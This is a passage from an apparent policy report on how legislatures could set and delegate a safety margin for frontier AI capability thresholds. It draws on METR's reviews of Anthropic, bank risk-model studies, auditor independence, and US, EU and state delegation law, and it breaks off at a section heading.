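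METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

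In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, in the week METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

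The estimate in August was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so a margin of k = 1.02 would have been enough to treat the threshold as reached. Anthropic had the estimate and knew it was uncertain, but the public report stated only that the central estimate was below the threshold. A rule with an explicit margin would have taken that choice away from the company.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline, and a faster baseline would make it smaller. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reads the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

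### How much the insiders knew

METR's main assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data included training metrics, the computation used in each area of training and benchmark scores for internal models, according to METR's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

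With unreleased models included, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress. A regulator that saw only released models could easily have missed the acceleration.

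Even so, access to the data did not produce a precise answer. METR's overall estimate was a factor of about 2, but it said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Its alternative analyses of the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Developers' advantage is therefore mostly their access to data. They are not necessarily much better at interpreting it, and a public body with the same data might do as well.

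The public can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern is real, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* nevertheless agreed with the report's overall conclusion. In both cases, the outsiders disputed how Anthropic reached or described its result more than the level of risk.

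There is also evidence that developers sometimes share bad news voluntarily. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the August report with disclosing a lot of new information that the company did not have to reveal, some of it alarming. Anthropic also gave METR the figures that METR used to criticise it. These reviews cover a single company that chose to invite them, so they are weak evidence about developers that don't invite review.

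It is hard to find a clear case in which outsiders repeated a developer's own test of a dangerous capability and got a much higher score. The jump from 5% to 71% on a class of security flaws comes close, but the low estimate came from a competitor rather than the model's developer. Meta designed the test and ran it first, and Google researchers later got the higher score from an OpenAI model. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that developers' estimates are good, because outsiders seldom get enough time with a model to check them.

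### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking has much better data on what happens when companies estimate their own risk. Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. From 2007, the international Basel II rules let large banks use their own regulator-approved models to estimate how risky their loans were. A bank that estimated lower risk could hold less capital.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the effect in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using loan-level data from Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups within one bank, rather than cautious banks with reckless ones.

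The banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the standard rules, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. A regulator could look for similar signs in AI. If a developer's private forecasts or security spending fit a more capable model than its reported score implies, the score is probably too low.

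*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, examines how banks report their trading risk. Each bank reported a loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The Basel rules at the time multiplied that figure by at least 3 to set the bank's capital requirement. If actual losses exceeded the reported figure five or more times in a year, the multiplier rose, reaching its maximum of 4 at ten times.

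This closely resembles a capability margin of k = 3 that widens when a developer's past estimates prove too low. It did not stop banks from underreporting their risk. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the risk estimate it had reported substantially more often in the next quarter. Underreporting was especially frequent when the financial system was under stress, and at banks with large trading operations.

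A developer could defeat a fixed k in the same way. If its model would score 16 hours under a serious effort, multiplying by k = 3 gives 48 hours and the duties apply. If its testers stop once the model scores 12 hours, the result is 36 hours and the duties don't apply. Letting a public body choose k therefore achieves little if the developer still controls s.

### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Regulators had found that different banks' models gave very different risk estimates for similar assets. Under the "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules give £100 billion and the bank's models give £50 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion.

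A similar floor could apply to a margin. Suppose a standard method gives k = 3 and a careful developer's own records support 1.3. A floor at 72.5% of the standard figure would let the developer use 2.175. Duties would then start at 18.4 hours, compared with 13.3 under the standard method and 30.8 under the developer's own figure. Good testing would still narrow the developer's margin, but by less than its records support. However, the floor requires a standard method, and none exists yet for elicitation gains.

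Supervisors also checked the models directly. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations at 65 large banks. These investigations increased the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models under review. Outside inspection moved the estimates in the direction one would expect from the academic studies, but it took about five years. The output floor is taking even longer, since the EU began phasing it in at 50% in 2025 and will not reach 72.5% until 2030, 23 years after banks started using their own models.

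The bank studies are good evidence that companies shade their estimates when a rule rewards them for it, but a legislature can't use them to predict how much AI developers would do so. A large bank makes thousands of loans and learns within a few years which ones defaulted. A frontier developer might release four models a year, and nobody can observe how much dangerous ability remains undiscovered in them. The money a bank saves by underreporting is also easy to calculate, whereas a developer mostly gains time, which could be worth far more or very little depending on its competitors.

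### What public bodies can find out

The main public bodies have very different resources and powers. Several of the figures below are from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff for all its work in 2025, and about €9 million for outside technical help on safety | Can demand it since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | By agreement with developers |
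| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | By voluntary agreement, including with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California | About $2 million a year, the Justice Department's estimate for SB 53 as a whole | Receives reports, with no right to test |
| New York | A new office, under a law that takes effect in January 2027 | Receives reports, with no right to test |

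The British institute has many testers but can't compel a developer to hand over a model. The AI Office can, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code thought the office needed a safety unit of 100 people. The state offices would struggle to question a developer's k because they have neither the staff nor the models.

Work on margins alone would not need many people. METR's assessment took about 27 staff-weeks. Two such reviews a year at each of five companies would take around 275 staff-weeks, or six people working full time. Testing takes more staff. If each test takes four engineers six weeks, and an agency tests 20 models at release and again after 6 and 12 months, it needs 1,440 staff-weeks a year, or about 31 people. The total of about 37 people is well under the 100 that the chairs wanted, although their unit would have many other jobs.

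Public bodies find it harder to recruit specialists than to fund their posts, because developers want the same people and offer them much more. Public bodies already rely on a small group of outside experts. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, partners with the UK institute, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If METR's methods miss a risk, several regulators and companies could miss it too.

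### Whether a regulator would be too cautious

An official who approves a narrow margin may have to explain an accident. A wide margin may delay useful models, but the people who would have benefited seldom know it. Economists have long made this argument about drug regulators, who get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one.

The best estimates suggest that this bias is real but not universal. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best limit for patients was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was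 therefore too strict for one cancer and too lax for the other, which is another reason to set k separately for each kind of risk.

Regulators also face pressure to narrow the margin. The EPA, for example, has usually applied a smaller safety factor for children than its tenfold default. Frontier developers are few and rich, while the people at risk from a narrow margin are scattered and mostly unaware of it, so an AI regulator won't necessarily err on the side of caution.

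A legislature can reduce both biases by stating the chance of a miss it accepts. If the statute set the limit at 8%, a developer and an official would both calculate k = 3.1 from the 20 invented gains. Any remaining dispute would be about whether the gains are right.

### What outside auditors would need

Auditors could check those gains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on companies' own statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. So an auditor today could detect carelessness in how a developer set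 its margin more reliably than deliberate deception about it.

METR's access shows how much the terms can vary. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit its summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

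The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

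Checking a margin would take some things that these arrangements don't clearly include:

- The original model, kept available for at least a year, so that auditors can repeat the first test with newer tools.
- A version without safety training and, where attackers could fine-tune the model, permission to do the same.
- Records of the token budgets, tools and staff time behind the developer's own tests, including tests that it abandoned.
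- The right to publish k, the gains that the auditors measured, and any disagreement with the developer.

The first of these matters most. Ten days of testing before release can reveal that the first test was weak, but it can't show what people will be able to get the model to do a year later.

Independence is harder to secure than access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties and the research centre it shares with some lab employees. It has also published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is stronger, because a company that disliked a finding about its safety margin could end the arrangement.

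Paying an evaluator creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

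A field experiment in India supports that preference. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator in Gujarat and 473 industrial plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

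The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than repeating six weeks of elicitation. But an AI law could copy all the changes. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors itself, and have a second team repeat one test in ten. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also let companies publish redacted reports while some regulators receive the full text. Those regulators could then see the gains on which a developer based its k without employing everyone who measured them.

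## What constitutional and administrative law allows to be delegated

A legislature that wants another body to set the margin's width must delegate that power in a way that courts will uphold. In the United States, a developer could argue that Congress gave away too much power, that it never clearly gave the agency this power, or that the agency misread the statute. In the European Union, a developer could argue that only the legislature may make the choice. No court has ruled on a capability margin, so the best guidance comes from cases on other subjects, such as telephone subsidies, tariffs and coal prices.

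### How much guidance Congress must give

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. But Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have almost always found one. Only two federal statutes have failed this test, both New Deal laws struck down in 1935. One of them let the President approve codes of conduct for nearly any industry, with hardly any standards for doing so.

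The Supreme Court kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no rate or cap, but requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the subsidies. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, which gave a rate of 25.2% for early 2022. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit.

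The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would pass the challengers' test without restraining anyone. The statute's word "sufficient" limits the FCC, because collecting far more than the subsidies need would break the law. The majority also accepted the statute's description of the subsidised service as "evolving", because the FCC had to apply the same criteria as technology changed.

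Congress could write a margin law in the same way. It could require a margin "sufficient" to cover what better elicitation is likely to reveal within a year, and have an agency recalculate k every few months. If the records supported k = 3, the agency could not choose 5 just to slow developers. Courts expect Congress to give more guidance when a power could affect the whole economy, so a margin that can delay major releases needs a more detailed statute than one that only triggers extra tests.

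Some lawyers had expected the justices to replace the test with a stricter one. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that the justices' interest in this "seems to be losing steam", probably because they have found other ways to restrain agencies.

### When courts want clearer words

One of those restraints is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The EPA had the power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and claimed that this let it shift electricity generation away from coal. The O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking West Virginia v. EPA and Its Impact on Health Policy* explains that the majority found the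 word "system" too vague to authorise such a major policy.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and sets limits, such as a maximum of 15% for 150 days. A statutory range for k would be a similar limit.

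It is unclear whether setting a margin is a major question. If duties cost $8 million per model, as in the earlier invented example, and applied to 20 models a year, the annual total would be $160 million, far less than the billions of dollars at stake in *West Virginia*. But a margin that delayed the release of leading models could cost far more, and AI is politically prominent. Congress would be safer assuming that the doctrine applies and clearly granting the power to set a margin.

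In an example from LawAI, Congress tells an agency to define frontier models by "technical conditions", and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. If the agency then adds a capability threshold to catch a new kind of model, a sceptical court might say that Congress never clearly approved the expansion. An agency that added a capability margin under the same wording would face the same risk.

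### Whether agencies can still define terms

For 40 years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view may still persuade them.

*Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for lawmakers by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) from the policy group Aspen Digital, interprets the ruling broadly. Its introduction tells lawmakers to get definitions right themselves "since they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

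In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that Congress often gives agencies discretion, and that some statutes expressly let an agency decide what a term means. It cited a law that requires nuclear companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined in regulations by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is close to what a safety margin law would do, since the Commission decides how much danger triggers a duty. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives another example, a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

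Congress can no longer leave a term vague and count on judges to accept the agency's reading. LawAI illustrates the change with a statute on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower, while manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because the term was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today judges would choose the better reading themselves, unless they found that Congress had implicitly let the department define the term.

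### Two sample clauses

Suppose Congress has set the threshold at 40 hours and an agency wants to use k = 3. A vague clause might read:

> A developer shall take additional precautions when a model approaches the capability threshold. The Secretary may issue appropriate rules to carry out this section.

An explicit clause might read:

> The duties in this Act apply when a model's score, multiplied by the margin factor, reaches the capability threshold. The Secretary shall by regulation set the margin factor between 2 and 5, high enough to cover the increase in score that better elicitation is likely to reveal within one year.

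The agency adopts k = 3, and the developer of a 15-hour model sues.

| Developer's argument | Vague clause | Explicit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gave too little guidance | Probably fails, because courts read words like "appropriate" in light of the whole statute | Almost certainly fails, because the clause states a purpose and a range |
| This is a major question that Congress did not clearly delegate | Could succeed if the duties are expensive | Probably fails, because the clause names the exact power |
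| The agency misread the statute | Could succeed, because the judge decides whether 15 hours "approaches" 40 | Probably fails, because 3 is within the range |

The word "appropriate" helps the agency somewhat, since *Loper Bright* lists it among the terms that leave agencies flexibility. But a judge could accept that the Secretary has flexibility over precautions and still rule that 15 hours is not near 40.

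Under the explicit clause, the agency would still have to justify choosing 3. As in SB 1047, it could change a number but not the measure behind it. Congress could fix this by also requiring the Secretary to specify the test and its conditions, including the token budget.

### Private bodies and future editions of their standards

The rules are stricter when the decision-maker is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies make rules for others with opposing interests. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to an agency, which could approve, reject or change them.

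*Consumers' Research* confirmed the distinction. A private company owned by an association of telephone carriers estimates the costs of the FCC's subsidies, but the FCC can revise the estimates and makes the final decision. The challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted the estimates, but the Supreme Court said this did not matter because they could not take effect without the FCC's approval.

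A group of AI developers therefore could not set a binding k for its competitors, but it could recommend one to an agency with real power to change it. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reject only if they were inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that this gave the authority too much power. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the rules. Another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023, though lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers continued. The FRONTIER Act follows the safer pattern, since the Under Secretary must approve each private verifier's methods.

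A law that refers to a private standard raises a similar problem. If the law adopts the 2027 edition and that edition sets k = 3, lawmakers have in effect chosen 3. But if it adopts future editions automatically, the standards body can change developers' duties without the government's agreement. Federal agencies can adopt only a fixed edition. Congress has more freedom, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain, and has sometimes adopted future editions. For instance, the legal definition of a "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published list of medicines.

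Congress used a compromise for toy safety. When the standards body ASTM revises its toy standard, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects within the first 90. A margin law could use the same procedure to raise k from 3 to 5 without a full rulemaking. Its weakness is that a revision can take effect without the agency's explicit approval, whereas the FCC reviews its contractor's estimates before it publishes a rate. Requiring the agency to approve each new k would be easier to defend in court and need not take much longer.

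### California and New York

State constitutions limit what state legislatures may delegate. In *Clean Air Constituency v. State Air Resources Board* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that lawmakers must decide fundamental policy questions themselves and give adequate directions when they delegate. A California law that required a margin, stated its purpose and set an acceptable chance of a miss would probably satisfy both conditions. The state constitution therefore did not require legislators to remove the Attorney General's power over definitions from SB 53, at least if they had kept the bill's guidance on how to use that power.

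California's courts have been less consistent about future standards. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the state supreme court said a law may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but adopting its future rules is generally an unlawful delegation. But in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), it approved a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in Alhambra to future pay in Los Angeles. The court saw a built-in safeguard, because Los Angeles was unlikely to overpay its own firefighters just to raise wages in Alhambra. A standards committee dominated by AI developers offers no such safeguard, because its members would be setting their own duties. California agencies that adopt a document by reference must normally identify it by title and date.

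New York's courts look closely at whether an agency has made policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's ban on smoking in many public places. The council had balanced health against economic interests, written the rules with almost no legislative guidance and little need for medical expertise, and acted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree. The same court used this reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

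The new office under New York's RAISE Act would face some of the same objections if it used its general rulemaking power to create a margin. Working out k takes technical expertise, which would help the office's case. But the office would have to weigh missed dangers against false alarms without instructions from the legislature, the kind of balancing the court rejected in *Boreali*. A clause explicitly authorizing the margin would remove most of this risk.

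New York's highest court has also rejected a delegation to a private regulator. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), it struck down a law that let the Jockey Club, a private organisation, license people in horse racing. A statute that automatically adopted each new margin set by a private body would be open to the same challenge. New York's agencies, like California's, must specify which edition of a standard they are adopting.

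### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

If an independent commission set the margin, it would probably have less protection from political pressure than such commissions once had. Congress had let the President dismiss their members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for the FTC and probably for most similar bodies.

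President Trump fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could fire them, overruling a 1935 precedent. It held that the President must be able to remove the heads of an agency that uses executive power. The FTC uses that power when it issues binding rules, investigates companies and enforces the law.

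A commission that set a binding k would also issue binding rules, so a President who wanted a narrower margin could replace its members. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices upheld protection from removal for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of a new AI commission could not rely on such a tradition for protection.

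Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If three of five commissioners came from the President's party, requiring four votes to change k would give the other party a veto. But it would also make it harder to widen the margin after a sudden jump in elicitation gains.

A statutory floor is better protection. A President can fire officials until one agrees to k = 2, but if the statute sets a floor of 2, no official can go lower. Congress could also create a panel that only publishes a recommended k. Its members might keep some protection from dismissal, because the justices left open whether the President must be able to remove officials who use no executive power. Developers could ignore the panel's number unless an agency adopted it, but an agency that chose a narrower margin would have to explain why.

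Congress also needs to put these limits in the original law. Justice Gorsuch noted that a President would probably veto a bill taking power back from these agencies, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. *Slaughter* does not apply to state agencies.

### What must stay with the EU's legislature

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law itself must set the essential elements and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

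The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about rules that let border guards stop, search and redirect ships while patrolling the EU's sea borders. The court annulled the rules because these powers involved political choices and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. It also held that whether something is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, so legislators can't settle the matter by calling it technical.

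Even a test method can conflict with an essential element of a law. An EU directive required energy labels to show consumption during use, but the Commission's test for vacuum cleaners used an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that many machines use more energy as they fill up. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that measuring performance in realistic conditions was an essential element of the directive, and a lower EU court annulled the Commission's regulation in 2018. If an AI law based duties on what a model can do in real use, a developer or a safety group might similarly challenge a test that elicited the model's capabilities poorly.

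The politicians who negotiated the AI Act have already used the rule on essential elements against the code of practice. In March 2025, seven current and former members of the European Parliament and a former Spanish minister wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. They objected that the code's latest draft let developers choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, although the Act covers those risks. Citing *Parliament v Council*, they argued that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed.

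Their argument is strong on the narrow point that a code cannot change the Act. Article 290 fits their case less well, because a voluntary code is not a delegated act and developers can comply in other ways. The final code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks, but it lists only four specific risks that all of them must assess. If a code set a very narrow safety margin, legislators might similarly object that it exempted models the Act was meant to cover.

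### Agencies and standards bodies in the EU

Other limits apply when the decision-maker is neither the legislature nor the Commission. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about private bodies that managed scrap metal subsidies, the Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts can review, but not wide discretion to make policy.

The judges applied this more flexibly in 2014, when the United Kingdom challenged the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In an emergency, this EU agency could ban short selling (betting that the price of a share or other asset will fall). The court upheld the power because ESMA could act only against certain threats, had to consult other bodies and could impose only temporary measures.

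*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office in this way, because the office is part of the Commission. It would apply to a separate EU agency on AI safety. Following the ESMA case, such an agency could probably calculate k from recorded gains, using a method set out in the law. Letting it decide how many dangerous models may escape the duties would be much riskier.

Harmonised standards are harder to classify, because private organisations write them but they have legal effects. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its stone supplier, the Court of Justice held that the harmonised standard for the stone was part of EU law, partly because the Commission had requested it and published its reference. The Court built on this in its 2024 ruling on free access to standards, which arose after the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission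 for four standards, mostly on toy safety.

If a harmonised standard set k = 3, developers and safety groups could therefore expect to read it and ask courts to interpret it. But treating standards as law also strengthens the *Meroni* objection, since a private committee that chose k freely would be making policy. The Commission would respond that it decides whether to publish a reference to the standard, and that developers may comply in another way. Each reference names a particular edition, so if the committee raised k to 5, the Commission would need to publish a new reference.

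### Whether the margin's width is an essential element

There is a good argument that the Commission could not set the width of the margin unless legislators had first decided how many false alarms to accept. A wider margin can bring many more developers under the rules, and the number of false alarms to accept is a political choice that affects both public safety and companies' freedom to do business.

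The opposing argument relies on Article 51(3), which already lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold. That threshold also determines which developers have extra duties, yet legislators treated it as non-essential. A margin could be even more technical, because it corrects for measurement error without moving the capability threshold. On this view, if legislators have defined the danger, experts should estimate how much of it a test misses.

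The second argument is stronger if the law states an acceptable chance of a miss, or at least a range for k. The Commission would then work out the consequences of the legislators' choice, as the EPA does when it estimates what level of pollution is safe. If the law required only an "appropriate" margin, the Commission would have to make the political choice itself, and the first argument would be stronger. Article 51(3) is no guarantee for legislators, because no court has tested whether the compute threshold is non-essential.

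## Whether review and sunset clauses correct a wrong margin

The power to correct a margin is of little use if nobody uses it. The European Commission, for example, can change the AI Act's compute threshold but doesn't appear to have done so. Legislators can try to force a decision with a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine a number by a set date, or a sunset clause, under which a number or a whole law lapses on a set date unless someone renews it.

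### Five devices

These clauses come in five forms, and the main difference between them is what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | What the law requires | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | A body advises the legislature whether to change the number | The old number stays, even if the report recommends a new one |
| Duty to review | A body re-examines the number and changes it if appropriate | The old number stays, though a court may order the review |
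| Duty to decide by a date | A body adopts a number by the deadline | The old number usually stays, though a court may order a decision |
| Number that lapses | Someone renews or replaces the number | The number disappears, or a fallback in the statute replaces it |
| Whole law that lapses | The legislature renews the law | All the duties end |

A court can order a late agency to act, but it won't order a legislature to vote. So when a reporting or review duty depends on the legislature for its final step, no outside body can enforce that step. The rule that applies if no one acts matters most under a sunset clause, because a lapse could leave developers with no margin or with a wider one than before.

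### The Clean Air Act's five-year reviews

The longest record of reviewing a legally required safety margin comes from the Clean Air Act. Since 1977, the Act has required the EPA to complete a "thorough review" of its air pollution limits, including their margins of safety, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The agency must then make any appropriate changes. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a federal appeals court called this duty an "action-forcing device" to keep the limits from falling too far behind the science.

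The EPA's timelines for particulate matter, ozone, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide, lead and carbon monoxide list 23 decisions since 1980 on the health-based limits. In the table, "changed" means the EPA altered at least one of those limits.

| Pollutant | Decisions | Changed | Kept | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2020 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2018 |
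| Sulfur dioxide | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2019 |
| Lead | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2016 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2011 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 12 | |

If the schedule had been followed, each pollutant would have had nine or ten decisions. Only two of the 23 decisions made came within five years of the previous one. The median gap was nearly nine years, leaving aside each pollutant's first decision after 1980.

About half of the decisions changed a limit, so the reviews were more than a formality. A review that kept a limit didn't necessarily fail, since the old number may still have been right. The delays are harder to defend. The EPA cut its limit on lead by 90% when it finally changed it in 2008, which suggests the old limit had been too high for many years.

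EPA has repeatedly tried to speed up its reviews. Its *Historical Information on the NAAQS Review Process* describes procedural changes in 2006, 2007, 2008, 2009 and 2018, several of them meant to save time. In the last of these, EPA (2018) ordered staff to be ready to finish the ozone review by October 2020. The agency finished about two months late, which was fast by its standards, and kept the existing limit. But the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) notes that EPA had also disbanded a panel of specialists that traditionally advised staff during reviews. An AI regulator could meet a deadline for reviewing k the same way, by consulting fewer people who understand elicitation.

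The Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 27 to 23 in January 2026 for a bill on air quality standards. The committee's amendments would extend the review cycle from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*. The EPA's actual pace is already close to one review every ten years.

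### Lawsuits and scientific advice

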